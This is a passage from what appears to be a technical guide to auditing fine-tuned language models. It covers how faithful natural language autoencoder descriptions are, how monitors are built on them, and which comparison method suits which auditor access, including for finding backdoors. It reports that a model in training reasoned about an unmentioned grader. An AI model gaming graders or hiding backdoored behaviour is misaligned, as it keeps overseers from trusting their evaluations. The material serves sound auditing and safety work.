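The NLA's descriptions usually began with the style and format of the text, such as a blog article with practical advice, and mentioned the harmful subject only in passing. The agent treated these repeated remarks about style as the main finding. The simplest method again had the best average, but it is well suited to narrowly trained models like these.

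### How far to trust the descriptions

A good reconstruction score doesn't prove that an NLA's description is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early evidence for this from Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

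In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested them on tasks that resemble auditing. Every score improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving but some scores fell, including one for whether descriptions mentioned the method behind a mathematical answer. An auditor therefore shouldn't choose an NLA by its reconstruction score, or trust an inherited SAE because it reconstructs well.

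The descriptions also contain plain errors. In an example from Anthropic, an NLA quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Bazzani and Mossing reduced such errors by rewarding true claims about the text during a short final stage of training, but using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The reward covers only claims that a judge can check against the text, but an auditor mostly wants to know about the model's reasoning. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes first rebuilding the source text from the activation, then having a separate model answer questions about the rebuilt text, which at least gives the auditor an intermediate step to inspect.

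Despite these faults, developers now commonly use NLAs to audit models before release, according to Bazzani and Mossing. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, for example, NLAs indicated that the model was reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to near-term safety work. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that turn activations into text, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. An outside auditor should do the same, and treat each description as a lead to test by steering or prompting.

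### Choosing a second look

The choice depends mostly on what the auditor has. No row of the table covers a backdoor whose trigger appears nowhere in the text.

| What the auditor has | Second look | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model only | A text tool trained on an earlier version | Themes to test by prompting, but not what fine-tuning changed |
| Fine-tuned model and base model, but no parent | Average difference on the first few tokens | The subject of narrow training, mixed with the effects of chat training |
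| Fine-tuned model and parent, little compute | Errors token by token, then the average difference | New directions that are active on the chosen text |
| The same, plus the fine-tuning data | The same comparisons on the fine-tuning examples, then a refit of the old SAE | Changes limited to the training subject, or to a trigger in the data |
| Fine-tuned model and parent, compute for about 200 million tokens | Delta-Crosscoder, with answers from both models | Small changes, as separate latents to label and steer |
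| The same, plus the fine-tuning data | Delta-Crosscoder with the data included, or stage-wise refitting if a backdoor is likely | Latents that depend on both the new model and the new data |
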